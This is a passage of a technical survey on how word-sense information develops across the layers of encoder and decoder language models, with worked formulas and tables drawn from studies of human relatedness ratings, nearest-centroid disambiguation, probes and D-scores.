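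They measured how much each paragraph shifted people's choices and how much it changed the distance between the noun's hidden state and the input embeddings of words associated with the meaning. The correlation between the two shifts peaked at layer 5, but the size of the model's shift reached a low at layer 6 and then grew until the last layer. So the layers where context had the largest measured effect were not the ones that best matched people. The exact peak is uncertain because the study used only 48 nouns. Comparing every layer with layer 0 may also understate how well later layers match people, if those layers encode meaning in a different form.

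### Agreement between people

An R² of 0.36 is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree with one another. For both datasets, the researchers measure this agreement with a leave-one-out method, correlating each participant's ratings with the average ratings that everyone else gave to the same pairs. They use Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of numbers.

In SAW-C, the average agreement was 0.77, with individuals ranging from 0.39 to 0.88. BETO's layer 12 scored 0.61, ignoring the minus sign, which would place the model among roughly the bottom 5% of participants. The English results were similar, with people averaging 0.79 in RAW-C, compared with 0.58 for BERT and 0.53 for ELMo. Rivière and Trott later applied the layer-by-layer procedure to the Pythia decoders, and none reached the human level.

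This human level is the score of a typical individual, although it is often treated as a ceiling. A model could predict the average rating better than most people do, because one person's ratings include slips and personal quirks that mostly cancel out in the average.

A rough calculation shows how much room there is. Suppose that all raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If any two raters correlate at c, then one rater correlates with the average of n others at

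c√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

With n = 12 and an observed agreement of 0.77, c is about 0.62. Under the same assumptions, a predictor that matched the underlying consensus perfectly would correlate at about 0.98 with the average of 13 ratings. BETO's 0.61 is below a typical person's 0.77 and much further below the best possible score.

### The expected layer

The highest-scoring layer may be a misleading guide to where the useful information arises, because the fit can level off long before its maximum. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) proposed a statistic that accounts for the improvement at every layer. They wanted to know how deep in BERT a classifier could first identify properties such as a word's part of speech or its role in the sentence. They thought testing each layer separately was inadequate, because information may be spread over several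 layers and later layers may discard it.

Their solution was a series of classifiers with access to more and more of the network. The classifier for layer ℓ uses that layer and all earlier ones. Let S(ℓ) be its score. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)

and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Both sums start at layer 1, so the statistic ignores whatever the classifier can already do with layer 0.

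Rivière and colleagues adapted this to cosine distances. Their regression for layer 1 contains the distance at layer 1, the regression for layer 2 adds the distance at layer 2, and so on. Suppose that a four-layer model has cumulative R² values of 0.10, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.35, starting from 0. The gains are 0.10, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, so

expected layer = (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.01) / 0.35 = 0.66 / 0.35 ≈ 1.9

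The score is highest at layer 4, but most of the gain has arrived by layer 2.

BETO's expected layer was 3.6 for the sense labels and 3.4 for the human ratings. It would have been 6.5 if all 12 layers had contributed equally, so the gains are concentrated in the first half of the network. The two tasks are also much closer on this measure than when each layer is evaluated separately. In that comparison, the layer that best fits the ratings comes six layers after the one that best fits the labels.

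The values are low partly because the cumulative method credits shared information to the earliest layer that has it. If the distances at layer 7 contain all the useful information in those at layer 3 plus some more, layer 7 gets credit only for the additional information. The expected layer therefore reflects how early information becomes available, even if a later layer presents it more clearly.

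Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argued that the expected layer is uninterpretable when the gains are spread across the network, as they were for the three most semantic of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks. For example, if half the gain comes at layer 1 and half at layer 11, the expected layer is 6, even though layer 6 contributes none of the gain.

Niu and colleagues prefer the name "layer torque" for the expected layer, because a gain at a later layer counts for more, like a weight further along a lever. In the four-layer example, adding eight more layers that each raise R² by only 0.005 would move the expected layer from 1.9 to 2.6. Niu and colleagues suggest examining the whole sequence of gains, or the few layers with the largest gains. In Tenney and colleagues' results, the largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks,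 and at layer 1 for six of them.

They also object that averaging layer numbers is a statistical fallacy because the numbers are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not a distance. The average is reasonable if layer numbers are read as counts of steps, because layer 6 comes after twice as many steps as layer 3. But it doesn't measure how much processing has taken place, since one layer may change a vector far more than another.

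Tenney and colleagues' classifiers also sometimes scored lower when given access to an extra layer, even though they had at least as much information as before. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, where a classifier learns accidental features of its training examples. Niu and colleagues replied that the scores then reflect the classifier's ability to generalize as well as the information in BERT. This problem is smaller for BETO, because adding a predictor to an ordinary linear regression never lowers R² on the data used to fit it, and with 812 pairs and at most 12 predictors, chance alone raises R² only a little. The AIC can still get worse if a layer improves the fit by less than the penalty for another parameter.

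The result also depends on the choice of sentences. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) found that for several tasks the expected layer rose when the examples spanned longer stretches of text. By varying the mix of short and long examples, they could rank seven tasks in 196 different orders. A task with a lower expected layer than another at every length could still have a higher one overall if its examples were longer.

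SAW-C avoids some of this difficulty because both analyses use the same pairs. But its sentences average fewer than five words, and the cue is usually next to the noun or separated from it by a preposition. BETO's values of 3.6 and 3.4 therefore apply to cues very close to the noun. A cue in another clause might take more layers to take effect.

The statistic should depend on the purpose. Someone who needs one set of vectors to predict human ratings should compare R² by layer, and in BETO, layer 7 would do nearly as well as layer 12. Layer 6 has the best AIC for deciding whether two uses share a dictionary sense. The expected layer is more useful for studying how early the information builds up, if the individual gains are reported with it.

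### The sense-boundary error

Even at BETO's best layer, its predictions differ systematically from the human ratings. Rivière and colleagues fitted a line predicting relatedness from distance and found that people rated same-sense pairs as more related than the line predicted, and different-sense pairs as less related. The model therefore places uses of the same sense too far apart and uses of different senses too close together. All the other models tested on SAW-C showed the same pattern. Trott and Bergen had already found it in English with BERT and ELMo, where the excess closeness of different senses was clearest for homonyms.

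The sense labels alone explained 61% of the variance in the Spanish ratings, compared with 36% for BETO's distances. Together they explained 66%, 5 percentage points more than the labels alone. The results were similar in English, where the labels for sense and type of ambiguity explained 66%, the distances from BERT and ELMo explained 37%, and all of them together explained 71%.

Trott and Bergen suggest that people rely partly on categories, which make two uses of one sense seem more alike and two uses of different senses less alike. BERT and ELMo have no built-in list of senses to produce such an effect. Rivière and colleagues point to the input embedding, which combines all of a word's meanings, so meanings that the context does not support may still influence the hidden state in later layers.

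However, any imperfect predictor would produce some error of this kind. When a predictor is noisy, the fitted line stays close to the overall average, so it tends to underestimate high ratings, which mostly belong to same-sense pairs, and overestimate low ones, which mostly belong to different-sense pairs.

It is possible to estimate how much of the error this accounts for. Suppose that the distances were just human ratings with random noise added, and that the noise had nothing to do with sense. If A is the R² of the labels and B the R² of the distances, the two together should then have

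combined R² = (A + B − 2AB) / (1 − AB)

For SAW-C, A = 0.61 and B = 0.36 give 0.68, compared with the 0.66 that Rivière and colleagues found. For RAW-C, treating each group of predictors as one gives 0.72, compared with the 0.71 that Trott and Bergen found.

The size of the error also fits this account, since a noisy measure of human-like relatedness would produce an error about as large as the observed one. With pure noise, the predicted gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs would be 36% of the human gap, the same as the R². The published R² values for BETO imply a predicted gap of about 40%, or 0.9 points on the rating scale, compared with 2.24 for people. The noise could come from many sources, such as some words' vectors shifting more than others' in any context.

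This doesn't rule out the explanations based on categories or the input embedding, but it means the residuals provide little evidence for them. A better test would use one person's ratings to predict the average of the others. If the residuals showed the same pattern after allowing for that person's higher accuracy, we wouldn't need to suppose that the models have special difficulty with sense boundaries.

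### Asking a model for its ratings

Rivière and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 chat model from OpenAI, the original Spanish instructions that people received and prompted it for numerical ratings. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the human averages, compared with 0.77 for a typical participant and 0.61 for BETO's distances. The sentences and human ratings were unpublished at the time, so they are unlikely to have been in its training data.

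Predictions based on GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had the same pattern of residuals as those based on BETO's distances. They underestimated human judgments of relatedness for same-sense pairs and overestimated them for different-sense pairs. Some of this pattern would be expected from noise alone, since GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were also imperfect predictors.

English results were comparable. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (2024), Trott found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with the RAW-C averages at 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a typical person. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2024), Trott had 94 new participants rate the RAW-C pairs and found that it took more than one of them, on average, to match GPT-4's correlation with the original ratings. This is consistent with the point that individual agreement is not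 a ceiling for models.

SemEval-2026 Task 5, a more recent shared competition, sets a related task. Systems read short stories that contain a homonym and predict how plausible people find a particular sense, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five people rated each item (*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, 2026). *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports its best results from prompting GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to assess the parts of the story separately and then combine its assessments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.731 with the average human ratings, higher than methods that used sentence embeddings or fine-tuned a smaller model. This score is not comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.79, because judging one sense in a deliberately ambiguous story differs from comparing two clear uses of a word. All these models are now old, so the figures probably understate what prompting can achieve.

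Prompted ratings and layer distances also measure different things. GPT-4 Turbo received both sentences together, with instructions about what to compare, and could use its whole network to answer. BETO processed each sentence alone, and the analysis reduced its two hidden states to a single distance. The higher score therefore does not show that GPT-4 Turbo's hidden states for *aceite* match human judgments more closely than BETO's. Outside researchers cannot check which of GPT-4 Turbo's layers best fits the human ratings because OpenAI does not give them access to those states.

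## Finding the layer where dictionary senses are easiest to tell apart

Dictionary senses are a simpler standard than human ratings. A dictionary sorts a word's uses into senses, so researchers can check how often they can identify the right sense from the hidden states at each layer. Computational linguists call identifying the right sense "word sense disambiguation". One method that uses hidden states, nearest-centroid disambiguation, needs labelled examples but no trained classifier.

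### Nearest-centroid disambiguation

The method starts with sentences in which people have labelled the sense of the target word. For each sense, the researcher averages the hidden states of its examples at a given layer to get a centroid. To classify a new use of the word, the researcher picks the sense whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to the word's hidden state. The layer's score is the share of new uses classified correctly, and repeating the procedure at every layer gives a layer-wise trajectory of scores.

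For example, imagine hidden states with only two entries. At some layer, two uses of "bank" in the financial sense have the vectors (5, 1) and (3, 3), and two uses in the river sense have (1, 3) and (1, 5). The centroids are (4, 2) and (1, 4). A new use, in "fishing from the bank", has the vector (2, 3). Its cosine is 0.87 with the financial centroid and 0.94 with the river centroid, so the method correctly chooses the river sense.

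At an earlier layer, the centroids might be (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the new use (6, 5). The cosines are then 1.00 and 0.98, and the method wrongly chooses the financial sense. The size of the margin doesn't affect the method's score. A component that all uses share can therefore shrink the D-score while rarely changing which centroid is nearest. The method's weakness is that it represents each sense by a single point. If the uses of a sense form two separate clusters, their centroid may lie between them, close to neither.

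Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, used centroids to show how context moves a hidden state. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The word's final hidden state was closer to the wrong sense's centroid in 2.43% of cases when the sentences were separate and 8.23% when they were joined. Adding a random sentence instead had no such effect, so the increase came from the other sense of the word.

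### Layer scores for BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa

In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) applied the method to every layer of several 12-layer encoders. They tested BERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained longer on more text) and DeBERTa-v3 (a later encoder from Microsoft). Some of the examples came from SemCor, whose labels come from WordNet, a large database of English word senses. They removed words with only one sense and senses with fewer than five examples, then built the centroids from 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The candidates for each test item were the senses of the same word and part of speech.

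The table gives some of their SemCor results as F1 scores, which normally equal the percentage correct when a method gives one answer to every item. The BERT column is for the version that ignores capital letters.

| Layer | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.68 | 49.11 | 48.22 | 49.03 |
| 2 | 52.69 | 59.63 | 61.16 | 62.01 |
| 4 | 62.98 | 66.79 | 66.02 | 68.61 |
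| 6 | 67.53 | 68.55 | 68.58 | 70.55 |
| 7 | 67.95 | 68.83 | 69.47 | 71.05 |
| 8 | 68.58 | 68.90 | 69.69 | 71.05 |
| 9 | 68.80 | 69.13 | 70.20 | 70.26 |
| 10 | 69.21 | 69.70 | 69.70 | 69.57 |
| 11 | 69.10 | 69.10 | 69.18 | 68.00 |
| 12 | 67.92 | 65.59 | 66.98 | 55.15 |

DeBERTa has the highest score on SemCor, 71.05 at layers 7 and 8, but falls to 55.15 at layer 12. BERT and RoBERTa peak at layer 10 on SemCor and at layer 11 on the second dataset, taken from the Oxford Dictionary of English. Teglia and colleagues link the earlier peaks of DeBERTa and ELECTRA to their training objective and put the best layers of both models between 5 and 8. ELECTRA peaks within that range on the Oxford data, at layer 5, but outside it on SemCor, at layer 9.

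The exact peak matters little for most of these models because the curves are flat after the first third of the network. By layer 4, each model has made at least 70% of its improvement from layer 1 to its peak. Between layers 6 and 11, the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA vary by less than two points. A small change in the data can move the peak. When Teglia and colleagues required ten examples per sense instead of five, the best layer of the BERT version that keeps capital letters moved from 10 to 11, with a lead of 0.01 points.

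The drop at DeBERTa's last layer is much too large to dismiss this way. Teglia and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between uses of a word in DeBERTa. On SemCor at layer 7, it was 0.61 for the same sense and 0.48 for different senses. At layer 12, the values were 0.82 and 0.79, so the gap had shrunk from 0.13 to 0.03. Some of this could come from a larger component shared by all the vectors, but that should hardly affect nearest-centroid scores, which also fell.

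The best layer depends on the measure. In the same averages, the gap between same-sense and different-sense similarity is largest at layer 7, which agrees with the scores. If we divide this gap by the average distance between different senses, roughly as the silhouette coefficient does, the result is largest at layer 5.

Teglia and colleagues applied this result by building a disambiguation system from only the first seven layers of DeBERTa and training those layers further. It scored 79.5 on a standard test, the same as a system built on all 12 layers, and took about 22 hours to train instead of 38.

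### Scores on the Oxford dictionary

The models' best scores were between 86 and 91 on the Oxford data, compared with about 70 on SemCor. Teglia and colleagues found that neither the number of senses per word nor unequal numbers of examples per sense explained the difference. Words had an average of 2.93 senses in the Oxford data and 2.82 in SemCor. When each sense had exactly five examples, DeBERTa's best score was still 88 on the Oxford data and 71 on SemCor.

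They concluded that the difference came from the examples themselves. Dictionary editors choose sentences to illustrate a sense, while SemCor consists of ordinary texts from the 1960s. DeBERTa's hidden states for different senses of a word were much less similar in the Oxford data than in SemCor.

However, this contrast is already present at layer 1, where different-sense uses have an average similarity of 0.26 in the Oxford data and 0.80 in SemCor. Same-sense uses average 0.83 in both. The hidden states at layer 1 are still close to the input embedding, which all uses of the same token share, so clearer sentences alone are unlikely to explain the low similarity in the Oxford data. The target positions may often contain different word forms for different senses, but the paper does not examine this. DeBERTa also scores 24 points higher on the Oxford data at layer 1, compared with 19 points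 higher at layer 7. The scores near 90 therefore do not reliably show how well the models use context.

### The most frequent sense

A score of 70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In most texts, one sense of a word is much more common than the others, so a system that always picks that sense can score well without using the rest of the sentence. Teglia and colleagues do not report this baseline. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) reports a baseline of 64.8 on a standard collection of 7,253 test items, but that collection includes words with only one sense, so the figure isn't directly comparable. If the baseline for Teglia and colleagues' SemCor items were similar, BERT would beat it by only four or five points, and BERT's first four layers would score below it.

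The results with five examples per sense are more informative. Teglia and colleagues leave it somewhat unclear whether they balanced the test items as well as the training examples. If they did, always choosing the most frequent sense would be no better than guessing. With 2.82 senses per word, guessing would be right about 35% of the time, compared with 71% for DeBERTa.

Using centroids from the last layer of BERT, Coenen and colleagues scored 71.1 on the standard test, against a baseline of 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. Their accuracy rose at every layer, whereas Teglia and colleagues found a small decline at the end. This small difference in the trend is unsurprising, because the two studies used different test items and Coenen and colleagues used the most frequent sense whenever a word was missing from their training data.

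A model can also score well overall but do poorly on rarer senses. Navigli's survey *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (March 2026) reports that leading chat models match specialized disambiguation systems but still often misclassify less common senses.

### Sense profiles in *LMMS Reloaded*

Before researchers compared layers systematically, many simply used the final layer or the sum of the last four. Loureiro and colleagues compared the layers of 14 versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, building centroids from SemCor and testing each layer on 14,645 labelled words from another corpus. The final layer was never the best. The second-to-last layer was best for five of the six versions of BERT, but in the large, 24-layer versions of RoBERTa and XLNet, the best were layer 15 and layer 8 respectively. Scores again changed little from layer to layer, with XLNet Large scoring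 between 71 and 73 at every layer from 6 to 23.

ALBERT applies the same weights at every layer, yet its 24-layer versions still did best at layers 10 and 12. A peak in the middle of the network therefore does not require layers with different learned weights.

Layer 0 scored between 51 and 54 in the four models for which the paper lists every layer, although it contains no information from the surrounding sentence. Some test words probably had only one candidate sense, and a word's form, such as the plural, can favour one sense. Only a curve's rise above the layer 0 score reflects context.

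Loureiro and colleagues used the layer scores to combine all layers into one vector. They called the set of weights a sense profile. If s_ℓ is the score of layer ℓ, as a fraction between 0 and 1, its weight is

w_ℓ = exp(s_ℓ / t) / Σ_k exp(s_k / t)

The denominator sums over all the layers, so the weights add up to one. The temperature t controls how heavily the profile weights the best layers. At the recommended value of 0.005, a layer that scores one percentage point higher than another gets about 7.4 (e²) times the weight.

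On the standard test, these profiles beat the usual choices of layer for 11 of the 14 models. XLNet Large improved from 65.7 with the sum of the last four layers to 73.8 with the profile, but BERT Large improved only from 74.0 to 74.2. On the data used to choose the weights, the profiles did about as well as the best single layer, as one would expect if neighbouring layers contain similar information about senses. The method is now mainly of historical interest. Its best version scored 75.5, and a system trained specifically for disambiguation had already reached 82.0.

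Loureiro and colleagues also tried a harder task in which the candidates were the senses of all words, instead of just those of the target word. The best layer of BERT Large was 11 on this task, compared with 23 when only the target word's senses were candidates. The harder task requires identifying the word as well as its sense, and earlier layers retain more information about the word form.

### Word-in-Context and Llama 2

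In the Word-in-Context benchmark, the task is only to judge whether a word has the same sense in two contexts. "Carry" counts as having different senses in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water", but "cup" counts as having the same sense when it refers to the metal cup of a jockstrap and the wax cups that bees fill with honey. People score about 80%.

Centroids can be used here too, by assigning each use to a sense and checking whether the two senses match. Loureiro and colleagues scored 67.4% this way with BERT Large. A more direct approach is to choose a cosine threshold for each layer and answer "same" whenever the similarity between the two hidden states exceeds it. But the threshold is the same for every word, so a word whose vectors vary a lot between contexts will often seem to have changed meaning when it hasn't.

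In their study of Llama 2, Liu and colleagues chose a threshold for each layer on 638 pairs and tested it on another 1,400. They standardized the vectors to reduce the effect of anisotropy. Marques and colleagues summarize the study as finding that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. This fits the preprint's results for repeated sentences, where the best layer was 7 with standardization and 8 without. For sentences that appeared once, the best layer was 12 with standardization and 6 without.

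The single-copy curve is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how many test sentences put the cue before the target word. But in both settings, accuracy rose in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. BERT Large did best at layer 22 of 24.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the decoder's need to turn information about the current word into a prediction of the next one. They tested this on the repeated sentences, using the hidden state of the token just before the target word. In "the bank of the river the bank of the river", this is the "the" before the second "bank". The first copy shows which word comes next, so a good prediction at "the" should contain information about "bank". Accuracy at this position kept rising with depth, while accuracy at the target word rose and then fell.

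They found the same steady rise with a prompt that asked for the word's meaning in the sentence "in one word" and ended with a colon. The hidden state at the colon, where the model is about to produce its answer, scored highest at layer 20, about as high as the repeated sentences. The best layer for reading a word's sense therefore depends on which token the researcher examines. With 1,400 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 1.2 percentage points, so small differences between settings or neighbouring layers mean little.

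Another way to give a decoder access to later cues is to let its tokens attend in both directions and train it further. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Llama with this change in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. The change helped the models represent the context after a word but weakened their use of the context before it. Also training the models to give matching texts similar representations helped preserve both abilities.

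### Trained probes

Cosine similarity includes every dimension, whether or not it relates to meaning. A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, here the sense of a word. It can ignore rogue dimensions and give more weight to those that distinguish the senses, so it may find information that cosine similarity obscures.

Coenen and colleagues trained a probe that transformed BERT's vectors to bring uses of the same sense closer together and move different senses apart. At the last layer, it raised the nearest-centroid score only from 71.1 to 71.5. The gain was larger at earlier layers, which suggests that their vectors contain more information about senses than cosine similarity measures. A trained probe can therefore make scores more even across layers or move the peak to an earlier layer.

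A probe can learn the task from its training labels, using features of the hidden state that have little to do with the property of interest. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

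The experiment used part-of-speech labels and hidden states from ELMo. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra non-linear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorizing the control task's labels.

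Memorization also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there and helps predict part of speech. So the layer with the highest probe accuracy doesn't necessarily represent the property best.

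This control task needs changes before it can test a probe for word senses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives a word such as "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. A sense probe has to separate uses of one word, so it can't be tested with a label that never changes for that word. One alternative would be to assign a random label to each cue word, so that "lamb" might get label A after "friendly" and "tender" and label B after "marinated" and "woolly". If a probe learned these labels as easily as the real senses, it might be recognizing the neighbouring words rather than the senses.

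Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run would lead to a correct answer. Success depended partly on the state's position in the text, so one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which accounts for the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy.

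Feng and colleagues trained probes for Word-in-Context and added control tasks with random labels. Their main results come from non-linear probes, which they chose because they scored higher than linear ones. They tested only the final layer, reasoning that it should contain the richest information about context. The layer-by-layer results for Llama 2 and the encoders give reason to doubt this, at least when cosine similarity is the measure.

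Even a selective probe, like a distance measure, shows only what information can be read from a hidden state. Marques and colleagues note that the network itself may not rely on that information.

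## Trajectories compared across model families

In BETO, the fit between cosine distances and human ratings improves for about seven layers and then levels off. Rivière and colleagues checked whether other encoders have a similar curve, and Ma and colleagues compared the D-scores of 21 encoders and decoders. The curves vary a great deal, partly because of the models and partly because of the choice of measure, words and sentences.

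### Twelve encoders and the Spanish ratings

The twelve models in the Spanish comparison belong to three families. The BERT family has four members: BETO, a version of BETO that ignores capital letters, a 6-layer model trained to imitate BETO, and a multilingual BERT. The RoBERTa family has two Spanish models and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. The ALBERT family has five Spanish models, with between 4 and 24 layers. Unlike the other two families, ALBERT applies the same weights at every layer.

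Rivière and colleagues calculated R² at every layer of each model, then averaged the results within each family by layer depth ratio. R² rose and then stayed fairly level in the BERT and RoBERTa families, but in the ALBERT family it rose and then fell substantially in the final layers.

This comparison was exploratory, unlike the preregistered main analysis of BETO. It covered only three to five models per family, and these were not independent tests. The five ALBERT models, for example, differ mainly in size. However, BETO and the Spanish ALBERT models were trained on similar amounts of text, about 3 billion words, so the amount of training data probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

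Rivière and colleagues repeated the analysis on the English ratings in RAW-C and found the same two trajectory shapes, but the model families differed much less.

Results from Loureiro and colleagues give some independent support. When they disambiguated English words by nearest centroid, their four ALBERT models performed best at 42% to 67% of their depth, and five of their six BERT models performed best at 92% or 96%. They also computed silhouette coefficients for 20 English words at the first, middle and final layers of four models. From the middle to the final layer, the coefficient fell from 0.328 to 0.273 in the largest ALBERT, fell only from 0.384 to 0.369 in BERT Large, and rose from 0.180 to 0.210 in RoBERTa Large. The contrast between ALBERT and BERT therefore appears with three measures and in two languages. The contrast between ALBERT and RoBERTa is less secure, because RoBERTa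 Large performed best at 63% of its depth in the nearest-centroid test, which is within ALBERT's range.

### D-scores in English and Chinese

Ma and colleagues took their English homonyms from a published list of words with two unrelated meanings and collected the Chinese ones from a dictionary. GPT-4o wrote the English sentences, and ChatGLM4, a Chinese model, wrote the Chinese ones. It is unclear from the paper's wording whether the 100 homonyms it mentions are the total or the number per language. There were 100 in each, because the tests comparing the two languages have 198 degrees of freedom, which is what 200 words in two groups would give.

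Some tokenizers could not handle one of the languages, which left 20 models for English and 19 for Chinese. The table gives the layer with the highest D-score in each model, its depth as a percentage, and the score in degrees.

| Model | Layers | English peak | D-score | Chinese peak | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bert-base-uncased | 12 | 7 (58%) | 18.5 | – | – |
| bert-large-uncased | 24 | 15 (63%) | 20.8 | – | – |
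| bert-base-chinese | 12 | – | – | 12 (100%) | 9.6 |
| bert-base-multilingual | 12 | 12 (100%) | 14.7 | 12 (100%) | 5.0 |
| roberta-base | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11.4 | 9 (75%) | 1.0 |
| roberta-large | 24 | 21 (88%) | 13.0 | 15 (63%) | 1.0 |
| xlm-roberta-base | 12 | 10 (83%) | 7.8 | 11 (92%) | 4.0 |
| xlm-roberta-large | 24 | 23 (96%) | 9.6 | 23 (96%) | 5.2 |
| deberta-v3-base | 12 | 5 (42%) | 24.4 | 8 (67%) | 6.5 |
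| deberta-v3-large | 24 | 12 (50%) | 25.3 | 15 (63%) | 6.8 |
| mdeberta-v3-base | 12 | 6 (50%) | 18.0 | 11 (92%) | 10.6 |
| gpt2 | 12 | 9 (75%) | 9.6 | 6 (50%) | 1.9 |
| gpt2-medium | 24 | 17 (71%) | 8.4 | 16 (67%) | 1.6 |
| gpt2-large | 36 | 36 (100%) | 15.7 | 26 (72%) | 2.5 |
| gpt2-xl | 48 | 48 (100%) | 15.8 | 29 (60%) | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 4 (25%) | 14.8 | 16 (100%) | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 (21%) | 16.9 | 23 (82%) | 6.7 |
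| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 6 (19%) | 16.9 | 24 (75%) | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8 (29%) | 15.1 | 9 (32%) | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 14 (39%) | 14.9 | 14 (39%) | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 8 (29%) | 14.0 | 10 (36%) | 6.9 |

The peaks range from 19% to 100% of model depth in English and from 32% to 100% in Chinese. Ma and colleagues conclude that no layer depth is best for every model. Whole curves differ, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact position of any peak. In English, Llama's D-score rises quickly in the lower layers and falls in the middle ones, while GPT-2's keeps rising into the upper layers. Models within each of the Llama and Qwen families have similar curves, but the encoders, which the paper groups as one BERT family, differ drastically from one another.

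Individual peaks are less reliable. The statistical tests show that the D-score varies by layer in every model, but they don't show that the best layer is better than the next best. In GPT-2, the Chinese curves are almost flat and never reach 3 degrees, so the difference between a peak at 50% and one at 72% means little.

The large shifts in the three Llama models, such as the one from 19% in English to 75% in Chinese for Llama-3.1-8B, also call for caution. Llama's English curves have a second, smaller peak in the later layers. The paper's text describes the Chinese curves as highest in the lower to middle layers and then level, which contradicts its table. If the early and late parts of the Chinese curve are nearly equal in height, a small difference could decide where the maximum falls. The change of language may then have changed which peak is higher without moving either very far.

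### Different best layers for the same model

Several encoders appear in more than one study, so we can compare methods on the same model. In the table below, the D-score column comes from Ma and colleagues. The next two columns give the best layer for nearest-centroid disambiguation, as measured by Loureiro and colleagues on the MASC corpus and by Teglia and colleagues on SemCor. The last column is for Loureiro and colleagues' harder task, in which the candidates are the senses of all words.

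| Model | Layers | D-score | Nearest centroid, MASC | Nearest centroid, SemCor | Senses of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bert-base-uncased | 12 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| bert-large-uncased | 24 | 15 | 23 | – | 11 |
| roberta-base | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| roberta-large | 24 | 21 | 15 | – | 8 |
| deberta-v3-base | 12 | 5 | – | 7 and 8 | – |

The best layer of bert-base-uncased is 5, 7, 10 or 11, depending on the method. Which models peak earlier also varies by method. By D-score, bert-large-uncased peaks six layers before roberta-large, but by nearest centroid on MASC it peaks eight layers later.

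Anisotropy may partly explain the gap in BERT, because it can shrink the D-score while hardly affecting which centroid is nearest. In the BERT model that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, anisotropy increased until layer 11, so the D-score could fall in the upper layers while the nearest-centroid score was still improving. The gap also matters less than it seems, because BERT's nearest-centroid curve is so flat.

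But these studies differ in their data as well as their measures. Ma and colleagues used homonyms in sentences written by a language model, while the nearest-centroid studies used all kinds of ambiguous words in ordinary texts, with WordNet's much finer sense distinctions. Isolating the effect of the measure requires comparing measures on the same model and words.

In BETO, the best layer was 6 for the sense labels and 12 for the human ratings, though layer 7 did almost as well on the ratings. Loureiro and colleagues tested 14 models on two tasks that used the same words. In every model, the best layer came 1 to 12 layers earlier when the candidates included the senses of other words. The best layers also varied less between models on this harder task, ranging from 29% to 58% of the depth, compared with 33% to 96% on the ordinary task.

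Models differ even when the measure and the words stay the same, as the D-scores show, but the size of the difference depends on the task. A claim that BERT disambiguates words at layer 7 is therefore incomplete without the measure and the data.

### Masked words and replaced tokens

The training task may explain some of the differences between models. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT learned to predict masked words. In the standard version, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces most of these with a mask symbol and some with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then predicts the original token at each selected position.

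ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 were trained to detect replaced tokens. A second network fills some positions with plausible substitutes, and the main model classifies each token as original or replaced. The main model's last layer only has to support this yes-or-no answer, so information about the word's sense might fade before the end.

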